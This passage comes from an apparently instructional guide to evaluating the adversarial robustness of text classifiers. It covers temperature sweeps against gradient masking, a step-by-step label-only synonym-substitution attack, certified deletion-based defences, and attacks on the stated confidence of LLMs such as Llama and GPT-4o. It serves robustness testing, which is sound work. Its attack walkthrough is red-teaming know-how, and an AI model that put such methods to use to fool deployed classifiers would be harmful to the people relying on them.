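Another option is to convert the logits to 64-bit numbers before the softmax. Converting the probabilities afterwards doesn't help, because they have already rounded to 1. With 64-bit logits, the top probability rounds to 1 at a logit margin of about 37 instead of about 17. This is enough for many overconfident models, but a classifier trained at a temperature of 200 can have margins in the hundreds, so its probabilities can still round to 1.

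### Sweeping the temperature

A temperature sweep repeats the attack on rescaled copies of the classifier and tests the resulting texts on the original. A convenient grid uses multiples of $M$, the median size of the margin on clean validation texts. Temperatures of $0.01M$, $0.1M$, $M$, $10M$, $100M$ and $1{,}000M$ cover the useful range whatever scale the developer chose, and a finer grid might add intermediate values such as $0.03M$ and $0.3M$. The sweep should also include the unmodified classifier, which has a temperature of 1.

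The number of attack queries depends mostly on text length. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that TextFooler averages 110 queries on film reviews of about 20 words and 733 on reviews of about 215 words. Attacking 200 validation texts at each of 11 temperatures would therefore take about 240,000 queries for the short reviews and 1.6 million for the long ones. Fitting a temperature to clean texts takes far less computation, but that method failed on the extremely underconfident classifier.

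On a two-class task, the results should form the bowl-shaped curve described earlier, with a flat floor. If the unmodified classifier's accuracy is above the floor, the difference is illusory robustness. With three or more classes, the floor may slope, because temperature also affects which edit the attack selects.

The evaluator should report the lowest accuracy across the temperatures tried. Ideally, a text counts as correct only if it survives the attack at every temperature. Using the lowest figure is legitimate because every successful adversarial text also fools the original classifier. But extra attempts can only lower the result, so for a fair comparison of two classifiers, the evaluator should attack both at the same number of temperatures.

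### A label-only attack, step by step

Scale-free losses such as the difference of logits ratio help gradient-based attacks, but a text attack can avoid the logits altogether by using only the predicted label. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, start with a heavily edited text that the classifier gets wrong, then repair it:

1. Replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the label changes.
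2. Try restoring each original word in turn. Among the restorations that leave the label wrong, keep the one that brings the text closest in meaning to the original, according to a separate similarity model. Repeat until any further restoration would correct the label.
3. For each word that is still changed, test a few random synonyms and pick the closest in meaning that leaves the label wrong. Use word vectors to look for a better one nearby.
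4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queries run out.

In the earlier example, four synonym swaps took a review's margin from 4 to −0.5. Suppose step 1 makes those four swaps and three others that have no effect. Step 2 undoes the three ineffective swaps, because the label stays wrong without them. It keeps the other four, because undoing any of them would raise the margin to at least 0.5 and correct the label. The process takes 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 22 queries and finds the adversarial text that TextFooler missed at a temperature of 0.1.

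Guo and colleagues compared five label-only attacks with TextFooler on a BERT film-review classifier. Their own attack, LBA, starts the same way as HQA-Attack but can revisit earlier choices. It also records which word positions have appeared in successful texts and uses this to choose which candidates to query.

| Queries allowed | TextFooler success | Label-only success | Words changed by TextFooler | Words changed by HQA-Attack | Words changed by LBA |
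|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.7% | 90.7% | 11.4% | 25.2% | 14.0% |
| 100 | 51.9% | 93.6% | 13.9% | 16.2% | 12.4% |
| 150 | 73.2% | 94.6% | 14.9% | 14.4% | 12.1% |

All five label-only attacks have the same success rate because they share step 1, and the later steps only improve a text that already fools the classifier. Longer texts take more queries. On reviews averaging 215 words, label-only attacks succeeded 87.3% of the time with 400 queries and 93.3% with 1,000.

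These success rates depend heavily on how much of the text the attack may change. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also attacked BERT on film reviews with 100 queries, but changed far fewer words. Their strongest attack succeeded 47.5% of the time and changed 5.9% of words. LeapAttack, which both groups tested, succeeded 37.6% of the time in their tests and changed 5.0% of words. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it succeeded 93.6% of the time and changed 17.0%. The classifiers may differ too, but the amount of editing probably explains most of the gap.

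Some of the successful texts are also invalid because their meaning has changed. In one restaurant review, for example, LBA changed "top notch" to "top buttocks". GPT-4o gave the original label to 91.5% of the clean film reviews but only 66.2% of the versions that LBA produced with 50 queries. Ten volunteers labelled 50 of the texts that LBA produced with 100 queries and chose the original sentiment 70.4% of the time. Counting only that share as valid would lower LBA's success rate from 93.6% to about 66%. News articles kept their meaning better. GPT-4o gave the original topic to 89.4% of the clean articles and 87.4% of the edited ones.

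### Signs that the search has failed

When a label-only attack succeeds and one that sees probabilities fails, the cause may be a query limit. Evaluators often treat this result as a sign of gradient masking, because the label-only attack has less information. But in Guo and colleagues' tests, label-only attacks beat TextFooler, which sees probabilities, on an ordinary BERT model at all three query limits. On a 20-word review, TextFooler can use 20 queries to rank the words before it tries a synonym, and then it may test dozens of synonyms for one word. With no query limit, it succeeded on 92.5% of texts from the same film-review dataset in Yang and colleagues' label-smoothing study.

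The evaluator therefore needs an ordinary classifier, trained on the same data, as a control, and should run both attacks on both classifiers with the same limits on edits and queries. If a new training method raises accuracy by 35 points under TextFooler but only 3 points under the label-only attack, the confidence scores are probably no longer guiding TextFooler's search. If accuracy rises by similar amounts under both, the gain is more likely to be real.

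The evaluator can also run a transfer test by attacking the ordinary classifier and trying the successful texts on the new one. If these texts fool the new classifier more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack is missing adversarial examples, as it was on DDi-AT. If few of them transfer, the evaluator learns little, because the texts may only just cross the ordinary classifier's decision boundary.

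Another check is to rerun the attack with larger edit limits. Accuracy should never rise as the limit grows, though it did for the ballot classifiers. With no limit, an attacker could replace the whole review with one of the opposite sentiment, so accuracy should approach zero. If accuracy stays high as the limit grows, the search is probably stuck.

Query limits are harder to interpret because some attacks make slow progress at first. *TextHacker* (2022) compares several attacks on a BERT classifier of long film reviews. Two of them, a genetic algorithm and a particle swarm method, had much lower success rates than the others up to 2,000 queries, but improved rapidly with more. An evaluator who stopped at 2,000 would have greatly overestimated the classifier's resistance to these two attacks. TextFooler gains nothing from extra queries once it has tried every word, so the evaluator should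 instead let it consider more synonyms per word or accept less similar sentences.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains a two-class review classifier with a new defence and compares it with an ordinary classifier. Each labels 900 of 1,000 clean reviews correctly. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Measurement | Ordinary classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Median margin on clean reviews | 4 | 31 |
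| Correct reviews with a probability of exactly 1 | 0% | 78% |
| Words whose best synonym ties with the current text | 0.2% | 81% |
| Accuracy under TextFooler, default scores | 18.0% | 52.0% |
| Accuracy under TextFooler, margin scores | 18.0% | 21.5% |
| Lowest accuracy in the temperature sweep | 18.0% | 21.5% |
| Accuracy under a label-only attack, 500 queries | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Accuracy on texts that fooled the other classifier | 46.0% | 49.0% |
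| Reviews that survive every attack | 15.8% | 18.9% |

The developer first measures a gain of 34 points. But 702 of the new classifier's 900 correct reviews are saturated, so up to about 70 points of its accuracy under attack could be illusory. With margin scoring, the gain falls to 3.5 points. The temperature sweep supports the smaller figure, since accuracy under attack drops from 52.0% at a temperature of 1 to 22.6% at 3, and is 21.5% at 10, 100 and 1,000.

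The developer then raises the share of words that TextFooler may change from 10% to 20% and then 40%. With default scores, accuracy barely drops, from 56% to 53% and then 52%. With margin scores, accuracy falls from 47% to 29% and then 22%, as expected when the attack can change more words.

Some reviews that survive TextFooler fall to the label-only attack or to transferred texts. Counting only reviews that survive every attack leaves a gain of 3.1 points. If we treat the two results as coming from independent samples of 1,000 reviews each, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The developer should report 18.9% next to the ordinary classifier's 15.8%, and train both models several more times before claiming an improvement.

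### A reporting template

A short report could use these lines, with a second column for the ordinary classifier:

- Clean accuracy: ___% on ___ texts, averaged over ___ training runs
- Output format: ___-bit probabilities, of which ___% equal exactly 1
- Median margin on clean texts: ___
- Attacks, software versions and scores used: ___
- Limits on changed words, similarity and queries: ___
- Accuracy under attack at default settings: ___%
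- Temperatures tested, and accuracy at each: ___
- Texts that survive every attack: ___%, with a standard deviation of ___ across runs
- Adversarial texts that kept their original label in a human check: ___ of ___

### What these checks can miss

The first three checks address only the scale of the logits. They won't help much if the attacks are poor, so the evaluator needs a varied set. Croce and Hein tested this approach on images with AutoAttack, which combines three gradient-based attacks and one query-based attack at fixed settings. Across more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, they found lower accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 models.

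Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. Tramèr and colleagues explain why a fixed set of attacks can't be the final test. They studied 13 published defences, nearly all of which had already faced attacks designed specifically for them, and reduced the accuracy of every one. No single strategy worked on all 13. Their successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original evaluations, and the improvement often came from finding a loss that rises only when the attack is closer to success. A text attack on a multi-class model can fail to meet this condition by choosing an edit that lowers the true class's probability without bringing any wrong class closer to being predicted.

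If a randomised defence deletes random words or adds noise before each prediction, an attack may keep a useless edit because of one lucky query. The usual remedy is to average the scores or gradients over many random draws. The evaluator should also query each final text repeatedly, since one wrong prediction doesn't show that the classifier usually misclassifies the text.

Someone has to read a sample of the adversarial texts to check that their original labels are still correct. Otherwise, an edit could turn a positive review into a negative one, and the classifier's correct prediction would be counted as an error. Stricter similarity limits make this less likely, but neither they nor the other checks establish that the labels still hold.

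### What certified methods add

An attack gives only an upper limit on true robustness. Certified methods give a lower limit by proving that no edit within a stated range can change the label. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) does this for any combination of word insertions, deletions and substitutions.

Their method makes many copies of a text, deletes each word with a fixed probability $p$, and takes a vote among the labels that the classifier gives to the shortened copies. Suppose an attacker substitutes $r$ words. The chance that the random deletions remove all of them is $p^r$, and in that case the classifier sees nothing the attacker changed. The attacker can therefore shift any class's share of the vote by at most $1-p^r$. If the winning class has a share of at least $\mu_1$ and the runner-up has at most $\mu_2$, the label can't change as long as

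$$2(1-p^r)\le\mu_1-\mu_2\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r\le\log_p\frac{2+\mu_2-\mu_1}{2}$$

Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit covers insertions and deletions. For example, if $p$ is 0.9 and the vote splits 95% to 5%, the formula gives 5.67, so the label is safe against any five edits. Even a unanimous vote would guarantee the label against only six edits.

The method takes a vote over the labels predicted for shortened copies of a text. The vote ignores the classifier's confidence, so rescaling the logits can't inflate the guarantee. Across five datasets, the median text was safe against two to eight edits. The method used 1,000 shortened copies to predict each label and 4,000 to certify it, and each guarantee held at 95% confidence. Accuracy on clean texts fell by 0.2 to 5.2 points.

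The guarantee applies to the new voting classifier, so it can't confirm a robustness figure for the original one. The guarantee is also poorly suited to short texts. Deleting 90% of a 20-word film review leaves two words on average, and the shortest texts in the study averaged 38 words. For sentiment, a wide guarantee may not be desirable, because changing "good" to "bad" is a single edit and a classifier that ignores it may be wrong.

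### Rounded and spoken confidence

Ties can also arise when a classifier is reasonably calibrated but reports its confidence too coarsely. If a service rounds confidence to two decimal places, an outside attacker can't see the effect of many useful edits. An evaluator with the logits can run the checks as usual, but should separately report robustness against outside attackers, measured with an attack that uses only what the service returns.

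Language models create a different problem when they state their confidence in words, as in "A, 80%". *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) adapted TextFooler to look for edits that lower this stated confidence. It tested two models, now several generations old, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows the share of questions on which the attack lowered the stated confidence.

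| How the model gave its confidence | Llama-3-8B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Reasoning first, then one confidence | 3.0% | 6.5% |
| Average over several sampled answers | 23.0% | 41.5% |
| A confidence for each step, then an overall one | 43.0% | 44.5% |

With the two simplest prompts, the attack almost never found an edit that lowered the stated confidence. The models may have been giving only a few round numbers, so that small changes in their uncertainty didn't change the stated figure. Temperature correction can't recover the missing detail, because no more precise figure underlies a stated 80%. Averaging several answers or asking for confidence at each step gives the attack a more detailed signal but takes more computation.

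An attack that gets little guidance from confidence can do worse than random editing. With the simplest prompt, the adapted TextFooler changed 15.9% of Llama's originally correct answers, while an attack that randomly substituted, swapped or removed words changed 57.1%. The random attack could make more kinds of edits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the confidence signal, but it is a good reason not to rely on a confidence-guided attack alone.

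Label-only attacks avoid the problem because they use only the model's predicted label. With 50 queries per film review, Guo and colleagues fooled Llama 2 on 89.6% of reviews, Vicuna on 96.6% and a version of GPT-4o on 71.7%. Liang and colleagues changed far fewer words and, with 100 queries, had lower success rates of 62.2% on Gemma 3 and 44.1% on a small Qwen2.5 model. Fine-tuning the Qwen model for the task reduced the rate to 32.1%.
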